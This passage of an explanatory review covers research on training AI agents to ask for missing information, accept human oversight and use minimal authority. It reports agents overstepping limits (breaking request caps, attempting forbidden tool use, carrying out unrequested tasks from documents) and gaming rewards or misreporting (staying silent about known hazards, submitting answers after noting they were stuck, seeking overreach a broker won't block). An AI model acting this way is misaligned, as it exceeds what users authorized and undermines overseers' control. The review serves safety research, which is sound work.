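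Overman and Bayati trained two copies of Qwen3-30B, one as the agent and one playing the human overseer, on 114 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Averaged over ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and the overseer intervened at 99.8%. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. One run did noticeably worse, with the agent asking at 19.3% of safe steps.

The detailed results list rewards and intervention rates instead of violations, but the intervention rates limit how many violations there could have been. The agent or the overseer failed to intervene at no more than 0.8% of risky steps on average, so violations can't have occurred more often than that. Without joint oversight, each risky step would cause a violation 70% to 95% of the time.

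This low rate depends on how the researchers built the scenarios. When the agent asked and the overseer responded, the next step was always safe, so the simulated human could never approve a bad action. The experiment therefore tests whether two models can learn to recognize the same risky steps, which is easier for two copies of one model than for a model and a person. Training also credited each choice with only its own step's reward, as MONA does. This worked here because penalties were immediate, but it couldn't teach an agent to ask early in order to prevent a later violation.

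The experiment was also unlikely to end in "play and trust". The prompts told the agent to ask about ambiguous or risky actions and the overseer to check them. At the start of training, both already did so at about 85% of risky steps. At a typical risky step in the smart-lock scenario, with an 80% chance of losing 40, asking benefits the agent as long as the overseer responds more than about 9% of the time. Overman and Bayati report ten runs, which they describe as successful, so there may have been others that failed.

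Real users may respond far less often, and designers can't control how burdensome they find each question. Overman and Bayati also warn about users who can recognize danger but don't know how to do the task. Such a user may answer every question by stopping the work. An agent whose reward includes finishing the task may then learn not to ask.

### When each side has private information

In the Oversight Game, both players know how risky each situation is. In practice, the agent may have read the code or inspected the shelf, while only the user knows how much a failure would matter. Overman and Bayati cite *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2024), which shows that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models the choice between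 playing and asking when both sides have private information.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at full speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the human operator can't see. On a sound rack, the grasp is worth 430 on average to an operator who worries about accidents. With a broken bracket, it is worth −840. The operator thinks that 30% of such proposals are hazardous, so the grasp seems worthwhile:

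0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

If the operator doesn't treat the robot's question as a warning, this estimate stays at 49 and the grasp goes ahead. The robot would lose 100 by asking and gain nothing, so it stays silent even though it knows the stack will probably fall. The shared reward doesn't help, because the robot can't convince the operator that this case is different.

The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question then raises the operator's estimate of the danger from 30% to 100%, and the operator stops the grasp. The robot doesn't know whether it is working with an operator who worries about accidents or one who would accept the risk. If each is equally likely, asking about a broken bracket gains

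0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320

on average. The robot should ask whenever the chance of a worried operator is above 100/840, or about 12%. How common broken brackets are doesn't affect this threshold. But an operator who ignores the meaning of the question will intervene only if more than 34% of proposals are hazardous. Tong describes the cases between these two rules as avoidable harm, since the robot knows about the danger and the operator would want to stop the grasp.

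Tong also subtracts a penalty for oversight only when the agent asks and the human responds. In the earlier table with a 10% risk, this would change the reward for "play and oversee" from −5.1 to −5.0. The human would then lose nothing by being ready to oversee, and would gain whenever the agent asked. "Play and trust" would still be an equilibrium, but a learning agent that kept asking occasionally could move both players away from it.

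Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn about the hazard from accidents. With a broken bracket, 90% of grasps topple the stack or drop the item. This never happens on a sound rack, so the first accident shows that the bracket is broken. Subtler hazards take much longer to detect. If a hazard only doubled the accident rate from 5% to 10%, Tong's formula implies that the operator's estimated probability of the hazard would take between 110 and 144 grasps on average to rise from 5% to 34%.

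The robot can teach the operator faster by asking, even when it expects to be ignored. In Tong's model of a slow-to-react operator, the first question changes nothing in that round, but the operator understands it by the next one. Asking lowers the reward without preventing the first accident, so before asking, the robot needs to be slightly more confident that the operator worries about accidents. If each later round counts 90% as much as the one before, the required confidence rises from 12% to 13%. Tong proves only that asking in this way is better than never asking, and doesn't determine the best long-run policy.

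A robot that asks too often loses this ability to warn. If 5% of racks are hazardous and the robot asks about all of them and more than one in ten of the sound ones, fewer than 34% of its questions will be about real hazards. An operator who knows this will do better on average by allowing every grasp, including those the robot has identified as dangerous.

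## Coding agents rewarded for asking the right question

Tong's robot has already found the broken bracket when it asks, but a coding agent often starts work without any sign that its instructions leave something out. It has to notice the gap, work out that nothing in the code settles it, and ask a question specific enough to get the missing fact. In April 2026, Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and supplies data for training them, released HiL-Bench, a benchmark for this skill. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) also used it to train a model to ask better questions.

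### Removing facts from a task

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half of them changes to real software projects and half SQL database queries. The tasks come from older benchmarks in which the agent is given all the information it needs. Annotators removed or obscured three to five facts in each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% of these gaps are missing values, as when a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones.

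To keep the agent from passing by guessing, the annotators rejected any gap that an experienced programmer would fill with a standard value, such as three retries. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passed close to 90% of the time when given all the missing facts.

Agents find many gaps only after they have started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in an SQL task when it could only read the task and ask questions, and 61% when it could also look at the database.

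The agent asks questions through a tool that plays the part of a knowledgeable colleague. The tool uses a fixed language model to compare each question with a list of facts missing from the task. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns that fact. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question". A vague request for more detail counts as irrelevant, and a question that covers two missing facts gets an answer to only one. In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

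Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

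### From full information to having to ask

The table shows how many tasks each model passed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the facts and then with gaps and the question tool. (The paper's text puts the best results with the tool at 38% for SQL and 12% for software, which differs slightly from its table.)

| Model | Tasks | Passed with all facts | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
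|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
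| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drop is steep partly because the agent must find every missing fact to pass. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four facts, it would find all four in 14% of attempts.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked 1.0 to 1.8 questions per task, too few to cover the gaps even if every question had been relevant. They mostly proceeded on wrong assumptions. In one run, GPT-5.4 matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to a database column that did not exist, according to the documentation. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only about a third targeted a gap.

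Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this for 45% of its "alignment" failures, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. That figure comes from nine of 20 SQL failures in runs where Claude had no tool for asking questions. With the tool, it happened in eight of 20, so having someone to ask made little difference.

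These were leading models in early 2026, and some newer ones do much better. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 was first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 77.3. The best models now pass about as many tasks when they have to ask for missing facts as the models in the table did when given all the facts. The four older models scored between 4.3 and 38.3 on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 24% across both kinds of task in the paper, so something about the test has probably changed as well. Newer models aren't always better, as GPT 5.6 Sol scored 32.3, below GPT 5.5's 39.7.

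Instructions alone can make coding agents ask more questions and pass more tasks. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in coding tools that programmers use. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 7% of tasks with its default settings. When the researchers gave it their own question tool and told it that it must ask or fail, it passed 53%, and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The best instructions they found for Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, raised its pass rate only from 3% to 15%. A rule against settling questions by inference from the code helped Claude Code most. That rule suits a benchmark where every task has gaps, but it would produce needless questions on a complete task.

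### A reward for each relevant question

Ask-F1 gives an agent one number at the end of a long episode, which is little to learn from. For training, Trinh and colleagues therefore score each question as the agent asks it. The agent gains 0.3 for a question that targets a new gap and loses 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also receives a reward equal to the share of the gaps it found.

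Suppose a task has four gaps, and the agent finds three of them and asks two irrelevant questions. Its reward is

3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45.

Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4, so its Ask-F1 is 0.67.

If a question has a chance p of being relevant, the per-question terms average 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 25%. The final term lowers this threshold. With four gaps, each new one found adds 0.25 to the final term, so a question is worth asking when p is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%.

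The reward therefore tolerates more wasted questions than Ask-F1 does. Suppose one agent finds three of the four gaps without wasting a question, and another finds all four but wastes five. The first has a higher Ask-F1 (0.86 against 0.62), but the second gets slightly more reward (1.70 against 1.65). I think the reward ranks them correctly, since only the second agent can pass the task. A user who has to read nine questions might disagree, and nobody derived the 0.1 from how much a question burdens a user.

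The two measures also treat repetition differently. If the two wasted questions in the first example had repeated relevant ones, the reward would still be 1.45, but Ask-F1 as defined would count them as relevant and rise to 0.86.

As printed, the reward has no term for finishing the task. An agent that asks four perfect questions and then submits nothing earns the maximum of 2.2, while one that solves the task without asking earns 0. The reward also does little to stop an agent from giving up on questions. Trinh and colleagues say the formula prevents this by setting the final term to zero if the agent finds no gap, but the share of gaps found would be zero anyway. An agent whose questions are almost never relevant earns more by not asking any. Che and colleagues' models similarly learned to stop answering when wrong answers were harshly penalized.

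### What training changed

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. The results in the table come from a chart in Scale AI's edition of the paper, *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues.

| Measure | Before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind |
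|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, SQL | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, software | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Tasks passed, SQL | 11% | not stated | 24% |
| Tasks passed, software | 1% | not stated | 7% |

The model passed more tasks even though it wasn't rewarded for passing, presumably because it could already use the facts once it had them. With 30 test tasks, the gains are small in absolute terms, at about four more SQL tasks and two more software tasks.

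The model also improved on a kind of task it hadn't trained on. Trinh and colleagues conclude that it learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, rather than tricks specific to SQL or to software. A simpler explanation is that it learned to assume something is always missing. Every training and test task had at least three gaps, so a general habit of asking would help on both. Testing the model on complete tasks, where it should ask no questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

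*Asking What Matters* (2026) suggests that choosing questions well can matter more than asking many. It used rewards to train a separate module that writes questions about incomplete software issues. With this module, a coding agent solved 36.8% of 250 issues after an average of 3.0 questions. GPT-5 needed 5.1 questions for comparable success, and the GPT models often asked about only one or two kinds of information. When the agent had the full issue from the start, it solved 41.6%.

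### Paying for what the answer changes

HiL-Bench gives the same reward for every gap, using a list that annotators prepared in advance. *SpeakRL* (2025) also rewards the timing and content of questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026) proposes CIGAsk, a method that scores a question by how much the user's reply helps predict the right answer.

In one of their examples, a user asks for the operating loss carryforward from a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019, but doesn't name a year. An untrained model asks for more context, learns nothing new and gives a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asks which period the user means and then gives the right figure.

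To score such a question, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The gain is

ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it).

Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiply it by 0.3 to get the reward for a question. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the reward is about 0.42. If the question is vague and the reply leaves the probability at 0.2, the reward is zero. A request for permission would also get almost no reward when no fact is missing, because the reply doesn't change which answer is correct.

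Using a frozen copy of the model to score the questions matters. When Li and colleagues used the model in training instead, so that the scorer changed along with the questions, the model's answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 79.5 to 60.7.

The gain can reward only questions the model asks, so a second term trains the model to judge when to ask. This term requires a label for whether the user's request is ambiguous.

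| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If the chance of ambiguity is a, asking has an expected reward of 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) and not asking has an expected reward of −0.3a. By this term alone, the model should ask when a is above one-third. Unlike the HiL-Bench reward, the total reward also includes the answer score, so it rewards the result.

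Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. They also removed parts of the reward to see how each part affected the results.

| Reward | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the gain | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the ambiguity term | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
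| Answer score only | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The ambiguity term mostly determines how often the model asks, and the gain makes its questions more useful. But even the full system asks many needless questions. About 16% of the training requests are ambiguous, and at that rate the model would ask a question on roughly 36 of every 100 requests, 22 of which would be clear. The same method led to far fewer needless questions with Gemma 2 9B, which asked on about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. With the same mix of requests, it would ask on about 16 of every 100, three of which would be clear. Its answer score was only slightly lower, at 77.4.

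GPT-4o played the user in these experiments, knowing what each request meant and cooperating. When a small 3B model played the user instead, the trained model's answer score fell to 67.7 and it asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. The small model's reply matched the intended meaning in one of eight manually checked cases. Training with an unreliable user thus teaches an agent to ask less, as the careless approver did in the file-cleaning example. The CIGAsk results also come from single training runs, with no real users.

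### When only the final result earns reward

Without reward terms specifically for questions, the CIGAsk model asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests. In March, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had described a related problem, which they call self-locking, in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. They found that an agent rewarded only for results can keep earning more reward without getting better at gathering information.

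In one task, an agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses a diagnosis. It earns a reward only if the diagnosis is right. As Qwen2.5-7B trained on this task, its reward rose, but the amount of new information it got from each question did not.

Zou and colleagues then replaced every reply from the patient with the word "Unknown". This lowered the untrained agent's accuracy from 41.3% to 30.5%, but the trained agent's only from 61.0% to 55.5%. Even without the patient's real replies, the trained agent was more accurate than the untrained agent had been with them. It had become better at guessing from the opening description, and it stuck more closely to its first judgment.

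This happens because asking good questions and using the replies each help little while the agent is bad at the other. Suppose a good question would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from 50% to 90% if the agent used the reply properly, but it does so only one time in ten. The question then adds four percentage points on average instead of 40, a difference that training can easily miss. Likewise, if the agent asks a good question only one time in ten, learning to use replies adds only four points.

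Zou and colleagues proved a version of this under simplifying assumptions. They also tested it by keeping an agent's questions the same and having a stronger model or a fixed rule interpret the replies. Informative questions were then much more closely linked to the reward.

Their remedy, AREW, marks each question as useful if the reply brought new information and useless if it didn't, then shifts credit from useless questions to useful ones. If an episode has two useful questions and one useless one, the adjustments are +1/2, +1/2 and −1, times a chosen weight. The adjustments always sum to zero, so the agent can't collect extra credit simply by asking more questions, as it can when each relevant question earns 0.3. AREW can also mark whether the agent's confidence in the right answer rose after a reply.

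This improved results in 27 of 28 comparisons. Success rose from 18.3% to 80.3% on a task where the agent has to infer a user's preferences, and from 21.3% to 42.3% on a set of hard troubleshooting problems. The exact size of these gains is uncertain, because differences of ten points or more may be due to chance. When Zou and colleagues reversed marks at random in the preference task, success fell to 40.0% when a tenth were reversed but only to 65.0% when a fifth were. The agent still scored 30.3%, well above ordinary training, when half were reversed and the marks therefore carried no information.

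It would be hard to train a model on HiL-Bench's software tasks by rewarding results alone. The untrained Qwen model passed about 1% of them in three attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward for passing and would have little to learn from. Rewarding relevant questions lets it learn long before it can finish a task.

In a customer-service test, the agent learned a different shortcut. It could repair a phone connection with its own tools or talk the simulated customer through the repair. Ordinary training rewarded it only for solving the problem, with no penalty for the customer's effort. As training went on, it had the customer do the work more often and used its own tools less. This solved some problems but not those that needed the company's tools. With AREW, its average reward after 70 training steps was 0.50 instead of 0.20.

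## A terminal agent penalized for using more authority than its task needs

A coding agent can do more than its user allowed even when it has all the facts, so rewarding it for asking about missing facts doesn't discourage this. It may open a file of passwords while fixing a typo, or edit a program when the user only asked for a suggestion. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a reward that directly penalizes overreach. The model typed commands into a terminal and called tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and outside services. It could also escalate a task to a human.

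### Measuring authority against an envelope

A program called the broker sits between the agent and the computer. Before a command runs, the broker reads it and estimates how much authority it would use. The broker then blocks the command or runs it in an isolated environment, and makes a second estimate from what actually changed. Each estimate has six scores between 0 and 1:

- **Write:** changing files or other data
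- **Execution:** running code
- **External:** reaching outside the environment
- **Secret:** reading sensitive data
- **Scope:** affecting many things at once
- **Persistence:** leaving effects that outlast the task

The broker keeps the higher of the two estimates for each score. It therefore scores a harmless-looking command that starts a hidden script on what the script did, and it scores a blocked command on what the command would have done. Each score for the whole task is the highest value any single action reached.

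Each task comes with an envelope, which sets out how much authority is enough for that task on the same six scales. The excess on each scale is

max(authority used − authority in the envelope, 0).

Suppose a user wants old thumbnails moved to the Trash, and the envelope allows 0.4 for write and 0.1 for persistence. An agent that deletes them permanently might score 0.5 and 0.9, so its excess is 0.1 for write and 0.8 for persistence. The same deletion would have no excess if the task's envelope allowed it.

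The score counts only the highest value, so an agent can't dilute one bad action with many harmless ones. But once it has read one secret file, reading another equally sensitive one doesn't raise the score. Tu and Tu partly make up for this with a separate penalty for the excess at each step, up to a cap.

### The reward term by term

The reward for a task is the sum of eight terms, each multiplied by its weight:

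| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| S | +0.60 | Success at the task |
| E | +0.20 | Evidence gathered before the final answer |
| H | +0.10 | Correct escalation to a human |
| P | −0.20 | Excess authority, with extra weight on secrets |
| B | −0.75 | Severity of blocked actions |
| F_r | −0.12 | Forbidden reads |
| F_u | −0.05 | Malformed or unsupported actions |
| U | −0.05 | Number of actions and repeated loops |

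Automatic checks supply these values, so no person or language model judges the agent during training. The paper gives no formula for P or B. The next table assumes that both run from 0 to 1 and equal 1 in the cases shown, that the agent always gathers enough evidence, and that the remaining penalties are zero. It also assumes that a correct escalation counts as success when the task calls for one.

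| What the agent does | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Escalates correctly | 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Finishes within the envelope | 0.60 + 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Finishes by overreach | 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gives up | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attempts overreach, is blocked, then finishes within the envelope | 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.20 − 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Attempts overreach, is blocked, then gives up | 0.20 − 0.20 − 0.75 | −0.75 |

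The agent that escalates correctly earns 0.30 more than the one that finishes by overreach, but this depends on the last assumption. If escalating left the task unfinished, so that S was 0, the escalating agent would earn 0.30, half as much as the overreaching one. The 0.10 bonus is far too small to make up for a lost success, so the designer has to define success to include escalation.

The penalty for overreach that the broker lets through is also fairly small. Suppose overreach always finishes the task, while the permitted method works with probability p. The permitted method receives an average reward of 0.20 + 0.60p, so overreach receives a higher reward whenever p is below two-thirds.

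The sizes of the penalties still affect training because Tu and Tu used Dr. GRPO. This variant of GRPO omits a division step that Che and colleagues found can cancel the effect of penalty size.

### Why a blocked attempt costs reward

A blocked command does no damage, but if it also carried no penalty, an agent could try the forbidden command first and fall back on the permitted method whenever the broker stopped it. On any task where overreach earns more reward than the permitted method, this would raise the average reward, however rarely the forbidden command got through, so the agent would learn to try it every time.

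The penalties in the table change this. Suppose the permitted method never works, so the alternative to overreach is to give up and earn 0.20. If the broker blocks a share b of attempts, trying earns

0.60(1 − b) − 0.75b

on average. This is below 0.20 once the broker blocks about 30% of attempts. A leaky gate can therefore still teach restraint. However, overreach loses 0.95 when the broker blocks it and only 0.20 when the broker lets it through, so the agent also has a reason to look for kinds of overreach that the broker doesn't block.

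Researchers faced the same choice with shields, programs that replace a learning agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes either penalizing the agent's original action, which teaches the agent that it was unsafe, or giving it the reward earned by the replacement. In the second case, the unsafe action earns as much as the safe one, so the agent doesn't have to learn to tell them apart.

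*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured what agents learn with a shield in place in a two-player version of the game Snake. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training, with and without a strict shield.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty for blocked moves | 698 | 906 |
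| Shield, −100 for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |

The agents looked equally good with the shield on, but when it was removed, the agent trained without a penalty for blocked moves did worst. Adding the penalty closed less than half of the gap between that agent and the one that had trained without a shield and learned from its own crashes. One possible reason is that the shield blocks moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is.

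Even a large penalty may not end the attempts. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block an agent's forbidden moves in the video game Pong and penalize it for each one. A trained classifier later took over from the person. Even after mastering the game, the agent attempted a forbidden move about once in 100 episodes. These attempts were so rare that it kept losing what it had learned about the penalty. They stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and random choice. Tu and Tu recommend using their training alongside permission gates and isolated environments, not as a replacement for them.

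### What the training changed

Tu and Tu trained the model in a single pass over 1,500 tasks, with eight attempts at each. They tested it on 500 others, including 200 from task families it had never seen. Their main measure, safe success, requires the agent to finish the task with enough evidence, leave everything in the required state, and stay within the envelope.

| Result over 2,896 attempts | Before training | After training |
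|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 68.92% | 99.27% |
| Safe success | 64.36% | 98.48% |
| Finished with excess authority | 4.56% | 0.79% |

Safe success rose by 34.1 points. About 30 of those points came from finishing more tasks, and fewer than four came from less overreach. The share of finished tasks that involved overreach still fell, from 6.6% to 0.8%. These figures leave out overreach in failed attempts.

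On the unfamiliar families, safe success rose from 689 of 1,020 attempts to all 1,020. But those tasks used the same broker and conventions as the training tasks.

The results provide little evidence about when the agent asks for help. Only 145 of the training tasks and 26 of the 500 test tasks were about recovering from errors or escalating, and none of the unfamiliar task families were. Tu and Tu don't report escalations separately, so an agent could score 98% overall and still escalate badly.

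The headline results also come from the best of three training runs. On a routine set of 206 test tasks, the runs reached 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29% safe success, compared with 61.65% for the untrained model. Tu and Tu chose the second run based on these scores and then tested it on all 500 tasks, including the same 206. The three runs average about 90%, which is a better guide to what another developer could expect from a single run. The other two runs sometimes produced malformed tool calls in unfamiliar tasks, but even the weakest run beat the untrained model by about 24 percentage points.

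The model had trained with a long prompt that reminded it to use as little authority as possible. To check whether it depended on this reminder, Tu and Tu removed the security wording and then cut the prompt to one line.

| Prompt | Safe success, untrained | Safe success, trained | Overreach, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.65% | 97.63% | 0.73% |
| No security wording | 60.92% | 97.63% | 0.97% |
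| One line | 57.95% | 97.39% | 1.46% |

Without the reminder, the model's rate of safe success on these tasks hardly changed, but its rate of overreach doubled from a very low level.

### Tests in other environments

The improvement was much smaller on other researchers' tests. On MetaTool, which tests whether a model picks the right tool, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 83.6%, so the training had not damaged this ability. On one part of FORTIS, which tests whether agents stay within the narrowest skill sufficient for a task, overreach fell only from 43.28% to 40.72%.

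The hardest test was ToolPrivBench, which Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. The ordinary tools fail at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. An agent overreaches if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones. Tu and Tu's training barely changed the overreach rate, which was 45.2% before and 45.0% after. When the prompt asked for restraint, the rate was 41.2% before training and 37.9% after, so the trained model responded somewhat better to the instruction.

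Tu and Tu then trained the model with the same reward on 400 more tasks, half of them in the style of ToolPrivBench. Overreach fell to 38.05%, or 26.65% with the prompt for restraint, and the model finished slightly more tasks than before. The same reward can therefore reduce overreach in a new setting, but the model needed training tasks that resembled that setting.

Yang and colleagues trained models for their own benchmark with a simpler reward:

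| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finishes with ordinary tools | 1 |
| Tries all the ordinary tools, then uses a powerful one | 0.3 |
| Uses a powerful tool too early | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Under this reward, overreaching early always receives a lower reward than giving up, whereas under Tu and Tu's it can receive a higher one if the broker allows it. With this reward, after an initial stage of imitating good examples, Qwen3-8B's overreach fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The comparison favors this method because its training scenarios followed the same design as the test. When one model was trained without the imitation stage, its reward fell to nearly zero. Tu and Tu skipped that stage and suggest that including it would have made their runs more stable.

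### When overreach pays more than the penalty

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied what happens when breaking a rule gets more useful work done. In one task, an agent completes computing jobs and may send a limited number of requests to an outside service. Nothing stops it from exceeding the limit, and extra requests complete more jobs. Shen trained a 4B model, rewarding only completed work and stating the limit in every task. Breaking the limit helped in only a quarter of the training tasks, but after 128 updates the model broke it to complete more jobs in 97.9% of test attempts.

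The remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty λ if the agent breaks a rule at any point. Honest work then becomes the better choice exactly when

λ > best reward with a violation − best reward without one.

By this rule, Tu and Tu's maximum penalty of 0.20 for overreach that gets through is enough only if overreach adds less than 0.20 to the average reward. This threshold is equivalent to the two-thirds chance of success calculated above.

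Shen used a penalty of 1 and tested the models on pairs of tasks that differed only in how many requests the agent was allowed to make.

| Result | Untrained | Reward for work only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low limit: broke it | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Low limit: finished without breaking it | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| High limit: made use of the extra requests | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

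The model trained with the penalty made fewer requests when the limit was low and still used the extra requests when they were allowed. It had learned to stay within the permission it was given, rather than to make fewer requests in general. One weakness is that the penalty is the same for one violation as for ten, so it gives an agent that has already broken a rule no reason to avoid further violations.

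In Tu and Tu's tasks, the envelope is fixed before the agent starts, so a human's reply can't widen it, whereas real permissions change as people reply. Shen tested the same trained models on new workflows in which the rules for evidence changed partway through. The model trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on work alone. In a harder version, the approval added conditions the agent had to meet before publishing. The rates fell to 62.5% and 27.1%, so even the better model often treated an approval as permission to go ahead when more was required.

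### Where the envelope comes from

An excess penalty is only as accurate as the envelope used to measure the excess. Tu and Tu knew each envelope in advance because their tasks came from templates, most of them written by AI tools under human supervision. They acknowledge that some of their judgments about sufficient authority may be wrong. It is less clear how much authority an ordinary request needs, as the disagreements among Pochampally's labelers showed.

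A record of successful work doesn't show what access the task needed either. An agent that opens five files and finishes the task may not have needed all five. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) gets this information from Agent Skills, which are written instructions for an agent doing a certain kind of work and often name the tools and files for each step. The method turns these Skills into practice tasks in which a main agent delegates steps to subagents and decides what each one may access.

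The method trains the model by imitation, without a reward. A stronger model carried out the tasks while it could see the procedure, and another check by a language model removed the faulty attempts. The trained model then learned to imitate the remaining 2,871 attempts without seeing the procedure. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a test of managing subagents. Precision is the share of the access granted by the main agent that was necessary.

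| Training | Precision, tools | Precision, files | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Full method | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Same examples with the permissions removed | 50.9% | 27.0% | 40.7% |

In one task, a subagent had to compare two satellite images. The untrained model gave it an entire folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it the two images, one file of supporting data and one tool for reading. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, and the untrained model completed four.

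An agent could raise its precision by granting too little, but it should then complete fewer tasks, and this agent completed more. The last row shows that examples of successful delegation can make a model worse at granting permissions if the examples omit them. A designer who prefers a reward could take the envelopes from written procedures, although nobody has tested that combination here.

### Praise that depends on authorization

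Some personal assistants keep learning from their users' reactions after release. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who asks an assistant to read a document and carry out the task described in it, then thanks it for doing so. Later, the user asks the assistant only to read a document that contains a task, which the assistant should not carry out.

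The researchers varied the feedback over a short series of conversations with an assistant based on Qwen3.8-27B.

| Feedback | Unauthorized execution afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Praise for carrying out requested tasks | 35.8% |
| The same, plus praise for reading documents that contain no task | 35.0% |
| The same, plus praise for reading documents and leaving unrequested tasks undone | 5.8% |

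The assistant deserved the praise in the second row every time, because the user had asked for the work. But it never saw a case where it should have held back, so the feedback didn't show that the action was right because the user had requested it. Wang and colleagues call the resulting mistake authorization conflation. More praise for ordinary reading didn't help, because the assistant had nothing to refrain from in those documents.

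In this experiment, the assistant learned by saving written lessons for later use, and its model did not change. Reinforcement learning from similar feedback had a less consistent effect. It raised the average rate of unauthorized execution by 3.0 to 39.3 points for all three models tested, but the rate rose in only eight of the 15 model-task combinations.

A designer who rewards finished work therefore also needs training tasks in which the agent could take an action the user didn't authorize but earns more by not taking it. Shen's paired limits provide such tasks, as do the 548 tasks, out of Tu and Tu's 1,500, that tempt the agent with planted secrets or with instructions that didn't come from the user.

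## How often deployed agents ask, and how people answer

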